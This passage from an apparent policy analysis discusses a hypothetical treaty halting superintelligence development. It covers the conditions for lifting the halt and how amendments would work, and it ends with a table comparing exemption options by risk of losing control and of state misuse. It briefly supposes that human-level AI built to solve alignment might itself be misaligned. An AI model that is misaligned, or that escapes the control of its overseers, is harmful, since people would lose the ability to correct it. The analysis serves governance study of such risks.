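World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. The list omits public consent, which the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement made one of two conditions for ending a prohibition.

These conditions appear in the commentary, not in the treaty's articles. The treaty has no end date, and amendments take effect once every member of its executive council agrees, so the United States and China could at first agree to resume development without meeting any of the conditions. Other countries could attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, but they couldn't block an amendment. If negotiators want the conditions to be binding, they will have to put them in the articles and say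 who decides whether the world has met them.

The evidence will be hard to collect while the halt lasts. Researchers could test their methods only on the models that the treaty permits, and a method that works on those might fail on a far more capable one. One shortcut would be to build AI roughly as capable as people and have it solve alignment. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, partly because such AI might itself be misaligned. A more cautious approach would be to raise the limit in small steps, only for the joint project, and have outside scientists examine each new model before the next step. Even then, somebody would eventually have to build the first superintelligence without having tested the method on one.

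### How the options compare

The ratings below are rough judgements and assume that governments respect the written limits. None of the leading AI powers supported any ban in late 2026, so a "high" chance of adoption means only that the option would be easier to pass than the others if a ban were being considered.

| Option | Risk of losing control | Risk of misuse by the state | Ease of checking | Chance of adoption |
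|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | High, because rival state projects continue | High | Poor, because any hidden site could claim to be exempt | High; European AI laws already exempt defence |
| State testing of other people's models | Low if testers can't train new ones | Low to moderate, because agencies might keep seized models | Good, with few sites and a cap on training | High; Britain already has a testing institute |
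| Defensive research, defined by its purpose | High | High | Very poor, because inspectors must judge intentions | High |
| Defensive research within the general training limits | Low | Moderate, because existing models can still spy and hack | The same as for a universal ban | Moderate |
| Waiver from a head of government | High once granted | High | Poor if the waiver is secret | Moderate to high |
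| Waiver from a legislature for a named system | High once granted, but probably granted less often | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Joint international project with a ceiling | Moderate, and unknown near the ceiling | Moderate, because members share control but get exclusive tools | Moderate, with one known project and all others banned | Low |
| No exemption | Lowest | Lowest for new systems | Hard at military sites, but any large undeclared cluster is a violation | Low |
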